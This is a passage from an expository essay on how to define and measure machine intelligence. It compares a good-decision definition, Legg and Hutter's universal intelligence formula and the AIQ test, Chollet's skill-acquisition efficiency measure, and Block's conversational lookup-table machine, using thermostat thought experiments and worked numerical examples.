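Requiring some learning is not enough to answer the objection, because a very simple device can learn. Suppose we add a rule to the thermostat in the cold room that makes it switch to the other button if the room is still cold after a full step of holding one down. It still scores 9 with the original wiring. With the wiring reversed, it runs the fan in the first step and the heater in the second, so the room is warm from the third step on and it scores 8. It scores higher than the person both times, but few people would call it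 more intelligent than she is. She could have used the same rule, and she could also learn to work a kettle, a lift or someone else's heating, whereas the thermostat can learn only which of two buttons works.

A definition based on learning therefore has to specify how much a system can learn and from how little. Chollet's formula is an attempt to do this, and the original thermostat, which acquires no skill, earns no credit under it.

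Learning also seems too strict a requirement in some cases. Suppose an illness leaves a chess master unable to form lasting new memories, but she still plays as well as ever and finds good moves in positions she has never seen. Most people would call her play intelligent. One could reply that she does learn during the game, because she revises her plans in response to each of her opponent's moves. But if this counts as learning, learning is hard to separate from ordinary reasoning, and the good-decision definition already covers good reasoning.

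### Which answers change the definition

Two replies defend the good-decision definition. One is to accept that thermostats are intelligent, which leaves the definition unchanged. The other is to deny that they decide anything, which changes only whether some systems get a score. Counting only hard decisions, requiring breadth and requiring learning all change what earns a high score. But counting only hard decisions does not solve the problem, because the thermostat still beats the person in the room with the original wiring.

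The denial also protects the definition less than it first appears to. We can tell the porter from the thermostat only by asking what each would do in other situations, which is exactly what an advocate of breadth wants to score. Someone who cares mainly about the quality of decisions can more simply accept that the thermostat is perfectly intelligent at heating this room, and deny that this makes it intelligent in general. The definition then doesn't apply to general intelligence until someone chooses a range of tasks.

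That reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks the person is more intelligent than the thermostat even when it is wired as its maker intended. The thermostat's choices in that room are at least as good as hers, so the difference must lie in what she could do elsewhere or in how she finds out what to do. A definition that accounts for either has to assess more than the decisions a system makes at its present task.

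## The case for counting performance across many environments

When people choose the test tasks by hand, the ranking can depend on who chooses. Legg and Hutter try to avoid this by including every environment that a computer could simulate, with one condition on the rewards. They want such a wide range because they consider flexibility a defining feature of intelligence. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

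### The formula

Legg and Hutter call an agent's score its universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The formula doesn't refer to the agent's inner workings, so π can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments in the set.

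V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, the average total that agent π would collect in environment μ over many fresh starts. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and an agent's expected rewards in them were 0.4 and 0.8. The agent's score would be 0.4/8 + 0.8/32, or 0.05 + 0.025. The second environment adds half as much to the score as the first, even though the agent's expected reward there is twice as high.

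An environment qualifies if a computer could work out its probabilities. A coin-tossing game qualifies because a short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out all other environments because some have no finite description and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and an agent with the same preference will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

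A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a low weight because describing it takes a long program. Environments like this do not affect the ranking of agents, since they add the same amount to every agent's score.

One objection to Legg and Hutter's measure is based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says roughly that all methods do equally well when we average over every possible problem with equal weight. In the cold room, for every wiring that stays as the person found it, there would be another that reverses itself as soon as she finishes testing. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they weight environments unequally. But this makes the ranking depend heavily on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that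 the formula measures performance in decision making, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

Money helps people achieve their goals in many environments, so the earlier objection about the ten billion dollars applies here too. In the discussion of a forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a commenter replies that money is part of the environment, so an agent can't take it from one environment to the next. The same applies to physical strength, because the formula treats even the agent's body as part of the environment. An agent does take its knowledge with it, so knowing how heaters work can raise its score even though owning one can't.

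### Why a crude learner ranks above Deep Blue

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks agents sensibly by comparing several simple agents. They can't calculate the scores exactly, so they reason about which agent would score higher.

Apart from agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. It still collects reward, because some environments give it some whatever it does, but it never takes advantage of a pattern.

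Deep Blue also gets a very low score. It does extremely well in one environment, chess, but that environment has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Suppose the shortest description takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play would then add at most 2^(−1,000) to the score, a number with 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. An agent that gains one hundredth of the available reward in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe would add vastly more, about one hundred-millionth.

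The next agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it could learn either wiring of the cold room. It can use some pattern in almost every environment, including very simple environments where Deep Blue would do nothing useful. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it above both Deep Blue and the random agent.

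Their argument doesn't show that Deep Blue beats the random agent, because outside chess a machine that keeps producing chess moves could do worse than one that tries actions at random. Their case for ranking the table-based learner above Deep Blue is stronger, but it depends on measuring general intelligence. Someone who wants good decisions at chess would rank Deep Blue higher on the same facts.

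Legg and Hutter then improve the learner by having it keep records for the last two rounds. In one environment, the agent can go up or down, and it gets a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The improved learner can discover that the best strategy is to alternate, but the basic learner can't, because it doesn't record its own last action.

Looking ahead helps too. On a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down for a larger one in the next round. Climbing and sliding yields over five times as much reward as resting for two rounds. Both learners usually rest because they consider only the next reward, while an agent that adds up the next two will climb.

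Legg and Hutter argue that each improvement generally raises the score, because the new agent can adapt to every pattern that the old one could. But it may take longer to adapt. A table covering the last two rounds has many more entries to fill than one covering only the latest observation, so the agent needs more experience before its records become useful. If only the latest observation matters, the agent with the shorter memory may do better.

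They are unsure where people would rank. A person should manage very simple environments, but much of the human brain specializes in information from the senses, and some learning programs might do better than people in unfamiliar, more complex environments.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is at the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats an agent of this kind as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter are among the paper's 14 authors, so it is better evidence that they still hold their idea than that other researchers have adopted it.

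### How learning speed affects the score

The formula has no term for learning speed, but slow learners usually lose reward while learning. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round. The second explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to 900.

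Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter. We could count each later reward for a little less, but someone would have to choose how much less, and different choices could rank the agents differently. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no such setting, so they limited the total reward in each environment to 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and the formula adds up the results from all the environments.

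In the environment that rewards alternating, for example, each possible reward is half the size of the one before. An agent that repeats the same action for ten extra rounds before it starts alternating collects 1/1,024 as much as one that alternates from the start. Other environments penalize delay less. One might give a single reward of 1 when the agent first opens a lock, so a slow learner would lose nothing as long as it eventually opened the lock.

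Legg and Hutter see this attention to learning as an advantage over ordinary intelligence tests. They call those tests static because they measure what a person knows and how well she solves one-off problems. Someone who learns very well but has had little schooling may score low on a static test. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after every attempt and sees how the person adapts. Such tests are expensive to run and the tester's bias can affect the results, but when the subject is a machine, a computer can take the tester's place. Legg and Hutter's formula describes a dynamic test, and they say an agent that scores well by learning quickly could be called "data efficient".

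However, the formula doesn't distinguish fast learning from built-in knowledge. An agent that alternates from the start because its designer programmed it to gets at least as much reward as one that works out the pattern. Legg and Hutter write that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but their formula scores it just as highly. Their best defence is that the set of environments is so large that even an agent with a perfect description of every one wouldn't know at first which it was in, and would have to find out from its observations and rewards.

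### Why they put no limit on computation

Several definitions that Legg and Hutter collected require an intelligent system to work with limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, in the best way to achieve goals. For the AI researcher Pei Wang, it is the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

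Legg and Hutter think a condition about limited computing resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real system already faces them, and the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person does, and argue that we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

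The rat example is a persuasive objection to MIRI's suggestion of dividing a score by the resources used. It doesn't count against Russell's approach, which is to look for the best program that a given machine can run. Russell's standard measures how well an engineer has used a particular computer, while Legg and Hutter want to compare any two agents, whatever they run on. They also regard efficient use of computation as a key goal of AI research, though not as part of what intelligence means.

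An agent can think for a million years between two actions without losing any reward, because the formula counts rounds rather than hours. A gigantic table of prepared responses, like the one Block imagined, could also score as highly as an ingenious learner. Legg and Hutter don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it really can solve a huge range of problems.

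This position is consistent, but the table's score does not indicate how much information the maker put into the table, which matters to advocates of the efficiency definition. Chollet's measure would count that information against the system. The rat example does not show that he is wrong to do so, because it concerns the size of a brain, not what the brain knew at the start.

### The cold room with more than one wiring

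The cold room shows both the strength and the weakness of breadth. The original thermostat scores 9 with one wiring and 0 with the other, so it averages 4.5 if the two count equally. The person averages 7. Breadth therefore reverses the result that caused trouble for the good-decision definition, and we don't have to settle whether a thermostat really decides anything.

But the thermostat that switches buttons when heating fails scores 9 and 8, so it averages 8.5 and beats her. To write that rule, its designer only needed to know that there were two buttons and that one of them worked the heater. With so few environments, averaging across them gives the thermostat full credit for what its designer worked out.

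A wider set of environments can change the ranking. Suppose a third room has a mains switch that controls the power to both machines and starts in the off position. The self-correcting thermostat tries one button after the other for ten steps and scores 0. The person tests both buttons, notices that neither machine starts, and uses the third step to find the switch and turn it on. She tests the buttons again in the fourth and fifth steps and runs the heater in the sixth. The room is warm for the last four steps, so she scores 4.

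| System | Original wiring | Reversed wiring | Average of two | Power off | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thermostat | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Person | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Self-correcting thermostat | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 0 | 5.7 |

With three rooms, the person is narrowly ahead. If the designer added a rule for the mains switch, we could add a room where the fuse has blown. Each new room requires another rule from the designer, while the person can often work out what to do by herself. The more varied the rooms, the harder it is to score highly with prepared rules alone.

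Adding rooms isn't enough, though, because their weights also matter. If the third room takes one more bit to describe than the other two, it counts half as much as either of them. The weighted averages are then 6.8 for the self-correcting thermostat and 6.4 for the person, so the thermostat scores higher again. If there were two different rooms like the third, with the same scores, the person would be ahead again. Legg and Hutter's set of environments is infinite, so no designer could prepare for all of them, but a designer could prepare for the simplest ones, which count most.

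### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because algorithmic complexity can't be computed and there are infinitely many environments to try. An earlier test, the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped to devise in 1998, avoids the first problem. People taking it continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each sequence is graded by a version of complexity that can be computed because it also takes a program's running time into account. Legg and Hutter admired the test but objected that the person taking it only watches, while success in the real world requires someone to be "more than an insightful spectator".

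In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built an interactive test, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They called its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns rewards and observations. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, in line with the weights in the formula. A plain average over the sampled programs therefore approximates the weighted sum without calculating the complexity of any environment. This avoids a lot of computation, since the C-test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

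Legg and Veness wrote the environments in a language called BF, which has eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest agent acted at random. The next simplest, Freq, records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first, followed by the three Q-learners, Freq,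 and the random agent.

All the learners scored lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world took longer to learn. Scores on the test therefore depend on trial length, a dependence that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid in the definition. Legg and Veness could not use the limit of 1 on total reward because they had no way of knowing whether a random program would exceed it. They instead used trials of a fixed length, which the tester has to choose.

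Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment could confirm that the AIQ measures intelligence. Experiments can show only that an approximation behaves as the theory predicts. Many of the environments were also very simple. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five did not produce very interesting environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many looked incomprehensible to the two researchers.

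Later work supports the test in part. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments and got similar results for Freq and the Q-learners but different ones for MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had found that changing the number of available actions made no real difference, but Vadinský found some effect. He judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and to the choice of reference machine.

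In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared Q-learning with two newer methods that use neural networks. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely after little training, and one of the newer methods learned faster than the other. The test can therefore detect differences in learning speed, but only if the trials are short enough for a slow start to affect the score.

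The most recent test in this tradition returns to sequences. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine, so a program is a phrase in ordinary language. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A bare computer would need a program containing the whole list, but a language model already contains this information and needs only the phrase. He gave the test to twelve language models, and they did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty (a correlation of −0.79). The method can calculate a question's difficulty before any person or machine has solved it, which avoids the problem that AI systems soon master tests with a fixed set of questions. But the model taking the test still only continues a sequence, so Legg and Hutter's objection to the original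 C-test still applies.

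## The case for counting how efficiently skills are acquired

On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent earns the same reward whether it works out the right action or its designer programs it in. Chollet sees this as a fault in any measure based only on results. If developers know the task in advance, he argues, they can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. The system may then do the task very well but fail if anything about it changes.

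His example of skill that comes from data alone is a lookup table. The table stores every situation from training with a suitable action. For a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action listed there. Its ability to generalize depends only on how it measures similarity, which never changes. Its skill still rises as the developer adds examples, because the nearest stored situation gets closer to the new one. In a video game that the developer can run as often as she likes, the table could in principle reach any level of play.

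Chollet thought much the same had happened with OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. The program could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character at the first attempt.

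We usually take skill as a sign of intelligence in people, and Chollet thinks we are right to. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for many other things. We can't infer that a machine has such abilities from its skill alone, because it may have acquired the skill in some other way. Chollet therefore locates intelligence in the process of acquiring skills rather than in the skills themselves.

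Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, adopt Chollet's definition. They consider chimpanzees less generally intelligent than people in the domain of sign language because chimpanzees can learn it, but much more slowly. However, slower learning shows this only if both species start with equally useful built-in knowledge. If human infants are born better prepared for language, that explains some of the difference in speed.

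*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Chollet as rejecting the assumption that intelligence is a quantity of performance. This is a little too strong, because his formula still includes skill, divided by what the system needed to acquire it.

### From learner to skill program

Chollet separates training from testing. In training, the task presents a situation and the learning system writes a skill program, which responds to it. The task scores the response and returns some feedback, and the system updates itself before the next situation. When training ends, the system writes a final skill program. This program responds to the test situations, and the system can't revise it.

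The frozen program may have a working memory and some ability to adapt, so it need not be a fixed list of responses. Chollet warns against comparing this test to a school exam, because a pupil keeps thinking and learning while taking one. He would describe an exam as further training without feedback.

Someone also has to decide how much skill counts as solving the task. This choice matters for an objection from Chen, who says that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes that everyone learns at a constant rate. Suppose Ann gets 90% of answers right after 10 lessons but needs 100 lessons to reach 99%, while Ben needs 30 lessons for 90% and 50 for 99%. Chollet's formula doesn't assume a constant rate, and it can compare them at either level. But if everything else is equal, Ann comes out as more intelligent at 90% and Ben at 99%, so the answer does depend on the level someone picks.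 (In another version of the formula, Chollet uses the highest skill that each system can reach, but he advises against comparing systems that end up at very different levels.)

### Built-in knowledge, experience and generalization difficulty

Three quantities describe how the system reached the required skill. Each compares program lengths with H(S), the length of the shortest skill program, S, that is good enough in the test. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S given x.

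The first quantity is built-in knowledge, P:

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

If S is 1,000 bits long and the starting system supplies 200 of them, P is 0.2.

The second is experience, E. At each step of training, we ask how many bits of S the new data could supply to the system as it is at that moment. We add up the answers and divide by H(S):

E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S)

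Because we ask again at every step, the same information can count more than once for a slow learner. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and a lesson contains 400 relevant bits that two learners both lack. The quick learner takes in all 400 at once, so its experience is 400/1,000, or 0.4. The slow learner takes in only 50 bits on each of the first three hearings and the rest on the fourth. It lacks 400 bits at the first hearing, then 350, 300 and 250. The total is 1,300 bits, more than the length of the whole solution, so its experience is 1.3.

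Generalization difficulty, GD, is the third. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Then

GD = H(S | T, starting system) / H(S)

If someone with both T and the starting system would still need 300 bits to write S, GD is 0.3. Chollet calls this version "developer-aware" because it accounts for what the developer put into the system. A simpler version leaves out the starting system and measures only how far the test differs from the training.

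He describes GD as the share of the solution that the training solution "explains", but his formula gives the share left unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he says GD is zero when the shortest training solution already works in the test.

The simplest program that fits the training data can fail on new cases, even though Occam's razor favours simplicity. Chollet gives an example with two training points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program fits both by answering "true" for anything above zero, but it gets the test point wrong, because −0.1 is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In his view, being ready for the future means keeping information that was not needed in the past. The longer program uses the same method as the lookup table, so Chollet's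 objection to the table must be that it needs so many examples, rather than that it stores them.

### Three systems compared

Chollet's full formula is, in simplified notation:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected GD / (P + E)]

Value is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and skill is the required level. The expected figure is an average over the courses of training the system might go through, and any course that fails to bring it to the required skill counts as zero. A system that succeeds only half the time therefore gets half the score. Chollet accepts that a system may also score higher with a better teacher, and says that a better curriculum increases the intelligence a system shows.

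This example applies the formula to one task, with value and skill both set to 1, and assumes that all three systems are certain to succeed. The hard-coded system contains the shortest solution from the start. The other two are the learners from the lesson above.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

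All three end with the same skill, but the formula gives each a different score. The quick learner scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the slow learner scores 0.3/1.5, or 0.2.

The lookup table also gets a low score, because its training covers almost every situation it could meet. The shortest program that handles all those examples will usually handle the test as well, which leaves GD close to zero. The millions of examples don't make E enormous, because the table stores everything it is given and no information counts twice. It can receive the whole solution only once, so P and E together can't exceed 1, apart from small overheads. By this measure, the slow learner that heard one lesson four times has more experience than the table.

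### Why the score falls as built-in knowledge rises

The hard-coded system's zero follows from a general limit. Having T as well as the starting system can't make S harder to write, because we could ignore T. So H(S | T, starting system) is at most about H(S | starting system), and dividing both by H(S) gives

GD ≤ 1 − P (approximately)

With value and skill set to 1, the score is therefore at most (1 − P)/(P + E), or (1 − P)/P for a system that needs no experience. This second maximum falls toward 0 as P, the share of the solution that is built in, approaches 1. It is 1 when half the solution is built in, about 0.11 when nine tenths is, and about 0.01 when 99% is.

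Below that limit, a designer can replace lessons with built-in knowledge without changing the score, but she lowers it sharply if she builds in what the learner would otherwise work out by generalizing. Suppose she gives the quick learner another 200 bits of the solution. If the lesson would have taught those bits, P rises to 0.4, E falls to 0.2, and the score is still 0.5. If they come from the 300 bits that the learner had to work out for itself, P rises to 0.4, GD falls to 0.1, E stays at 0.4, and the score drops to 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13.

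### What the thermostat scores

The original thermostat in the cold room scores about 0. Its maker built in the whole solution, so P is about 1 and GD about 0.

A thermostat that learned the rule would do no better. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 bits, one of which specifies the button, and the self-correcting thermostat has to learn only that bit, so P is 0.95 and E is 0.05. If the test uses the same wiring as the training, the simplest rule that heated the room in training also heats it in the test, so GD and the score are both zero. Even a learner that started with nothing and worked out the entire rule from two examples would score zero on this task.

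The person also scores zero in the room as its maker wired it, so the formula doesn't rank her above the thermostat there. It ranks her higher only if we include tasks where the test differs from the training. For example, we could let both train with the power on and then test them with the mains switch off. Holding down the left button no longer works, so GD is above zero. The person may have noticed the switch during training, when she had no use for it, and she can get a positive score by turning it on. The thermostat never reaches the required skill, so it still scores zero.

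Measuring how efficiently skills are acquired answers the thermostat objection without denying that the thermostat decides well. But it also gives Deep Blue the same score as a thermostat if each contains the whole solution to its own task, even though Deep Blue's task is vastly harder. Someone who thinks superb chess takes more intelligence than heating a room, however the player got its moves, will find the equal scores hard to accept.

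### Whether anyone can calculate the score

All three quantities depend on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute in general. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can even guarantee an estimate within a million bits of the true value, or within any other fixed margin, for every string. We can often find a shorter program for a string than the one we have, but we can't generally prove that it is the shortest.

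Chollet proposes using "a computable approximation" of the formula to guide research. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) made the most direct attempt at one in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*. They asked AI systems to write programs for everyday computer tasks, each laid out as a diagram of connected steps. To estimate generalization difficulty, they measured how far the correct program's diagram was from the most similar one in training, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A program that searches Google was about 0.3 away from one that also saves the results to a file. A program that runs jobs on a schedule was 0.96 away from one that plays YouTube videos.

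To get a number that a computer can calculate, they had to change what it measures. They defined experience as computing power multiplied by training time, on a logarithmic scale. They set built-in knowledge to the same constant for every system, even though they list previously learned settings as one form of it. A system that had already trained on a vast library would therefore receive no penalty for what it learned there, although Chollet wanted to expose exactly this kind of skill. They expected to replace the constant as they tested more complex systems.

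*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) focuses on one of the three quantities. It estimates how much information a designer has to supply, beyond the training data, for a system to generalize on a task. This suggests that researchers can measure something close to generalization difficulty without finding the shortest solution. But such a measure describes the task, so they would still need a separate measure of what a particular system knew at the start.

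Chollet says it would usually be impractical to measure built-in knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge and can reach the same skill at the same tasks. The system that needs less experience on average is then the more intelligent. The two learners in the table can be ranked this way without figures for P or GD. The quick learner ranks first as long as both learners have the same P and the same GD, and GD is above zero. The method can't compare either learner with the hard-coded system, which starts with different knowledge.

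### How the choice of programming language affects the ranking

Gurevich also shows that GD can change drastically with the language used to measure program lengths. He imagines a task where the missing part of the solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, GD is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. A fixed difference between two languages hardly matters when the programs are very long, but it can largely determine the ratio when they are short.

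The same change affects P and E in the opposite direction. Their numerators are differences between two lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out in the numerators but remain in the denominators. The quick learner's score becomes about 1,667, the hard-coded system's 1,000 and the slow learner's 667, so the hard-coded system now outscores the slow learner even though it learns nothing.

Nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich agrees that we could in principle fix a language chosen to contain as little information as possible. A few extra bits would matter little in the example, because the hard-coded system overtakes the slow learner only when every program is more than 600 bits longer. But 600 bits is just 75 characters of ordinary text, and scores for short solutions are much more sensitive to extra bits. The thermostat's rule is 20 bits long, so an extra 10 bits per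 program would raise its score from 0 to 0.5, the same as the quick learner's original score. The thermostat's score is therefore reliably low only if we ignore overheads that may be as long as its rule.

### When the system seems to start from almost nothing

When P + E is close to zero, a small error in either term can also change the score greatly. Suppose P and E are both 0.01 and GD is 0.3, which gives a score of 15. If P is really 0, the score is 30. An error of the same size in the slow learner's P would change its score by less than 1%. Such high scores also distort the average over tasks, because a single score of 30 adds more to the total than 59 tasks on which the quick learner scores 0.5.

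Such cases should be rare, since a system is unlikely to reach the required skill with almost no information. But they can arise because Chollet measures knowledge against the shortest solution. Suppose a game has several very different winning methods, and a developer hard-codes a long one that would be little help in writing the shortest. P is then small, even though the system already has the skill and needs no training. If the training situations also contain little of the shortest solution, GD is large, and the hard-coded system gets an enormous score.

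Chollet clearly doesn't intend this. He says that a system that can already do well in the test will have a very low GD and a poor score. His verbal description of GD would give that result, because it measures how much more information we need to produce any program that is good enough, and this system already contains one. The formula instead measures the information needed to produce the shortest one. Measuring P and GD against any adequate program would fix this, though it would make both harder to calculate.

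*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure to living things and adds a small positive number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The same fix would work here, but the score would then depend on the number chosen. Adding 0.01 lowers the score from 15 to 10, and adding 0.1 lowers it to 2.5.

### Computing, time, energy and risk

Two learners may need the same four examples to reach the same skill, one after a minute of calculation and the other after a century. If they start with the same knowledge, Chollet's formula gives them the same score, because it counts only information. He deliberately leaves out other kinds of efficiency that he says a definition could include: the computing needed to learn a skill or to use it, the time taken, the energy used, and the risk involved in gathering experience. Risk matters to a child learning to cross a road, who can't safely make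 many mistakes.

Chollet left these out because he thought information efficiency was the most useful target for AI research at the time. He notes that it is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency, since a learner that needs fewer attempts tends to use less energy and have fewer accidents. It is a poor proxy for computing efficiency, because a system may learn from fewer examples by computing for longer.

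This also answers another of Chen's objections, that AI systems would rank far above people under the definition because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. Chollet's formula doesn't reward speed. A system that needs 100,000 examples, however quickly it processes them, is likely to score worse than a person who needs five.

Some researchers count other resources. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) divides an agent's expected performance by the computing effort it spends. Like MIRI's proposal, this rewards efficient action rather than efficient learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides what a system gains from learning by the energy it dissipates while learning. By this measure, a trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency but "not zero intelligence", because the paper separately measures what the system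 already has. Chollet's definition does not include a separate measure of this kind.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made of unfamiliar game-like environments and measures efficiency by how many actions a system takes to solve each one the first time it encounters it. Counting actions makes it easy to compare people with machines, and a system that takes fewer actions usually takes fewer risks. But it doesn't measure computation, so a machine could calculate for a day between two moves without changing the count.

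Efficiency is also commonly measured in money. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measured how much AI models improved at chess, Go and Hex for each dollar spent on learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved by an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 reached the highest level of play. The two models would therefore rank in opposite orders under the efficiency definition and a definition based on results. But the rates depend on what companies charge, so a price cut could make a model look like a better learner.

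Adding several kinds of resources together again raises the problem of how to weight them. *A Matter of Time* adds up the data, energy, development and time a system requires, and recommends publishing each amount alongside the total so that readers can see whether the result depends on the weights. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring intelligence first and then determining how much energy the system needs to achieve it. Chollet's narrower formula has the advantage of expressing built-in knowledge and experience as shares of the same solution, so they can be added without conversion.

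### What the formula is for

Gurevich finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. But he doesn't think the approach depends on the mathematics, which could serve as inspiration rather than something to calculate. He accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's model, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since people use the word "intelligence" so broadly that no model is likely to fit it well.

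Chollet doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence, and he says that his own leaves out some facets of it. He offers it as a guide for research on flexible AI, and suggests that researchers could treat building an intelligent system as a search for the highest score on an approximation of his formula. Admitting that the definition is incomplete is a fair answer to critics who complain that it ignores creativity or emotional intelligence. It is a weaker defence against the problem of the hidden solution, because a developer could get a higher score by building in a long solution that the formula doesn't account for.

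## Whether it matters how a skill was acquired

Suppose two students, Maya and Tom, get the same mark in the same exam. Maya taught herself from a short textbook, while Tom needed five years of private lessons. If they started with the same knowledge, Maya is more intelligent by the efficiency definition. They are equally intelligent by the good-decision definition, as long as they would answer any further question equally well.

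But they may be alike only in this subject. If so, Maya will probably do better when they both start a new one, which can explain why she seems more intelligent. It is harder to say whether one system could be more intelligent than another if they behaved alike in everything from now on, including how they learned.

### A machine that looks up its side of a conversation

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

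Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's replies consistent, they might write down whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the questioner replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

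The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question before answering, and the programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began.

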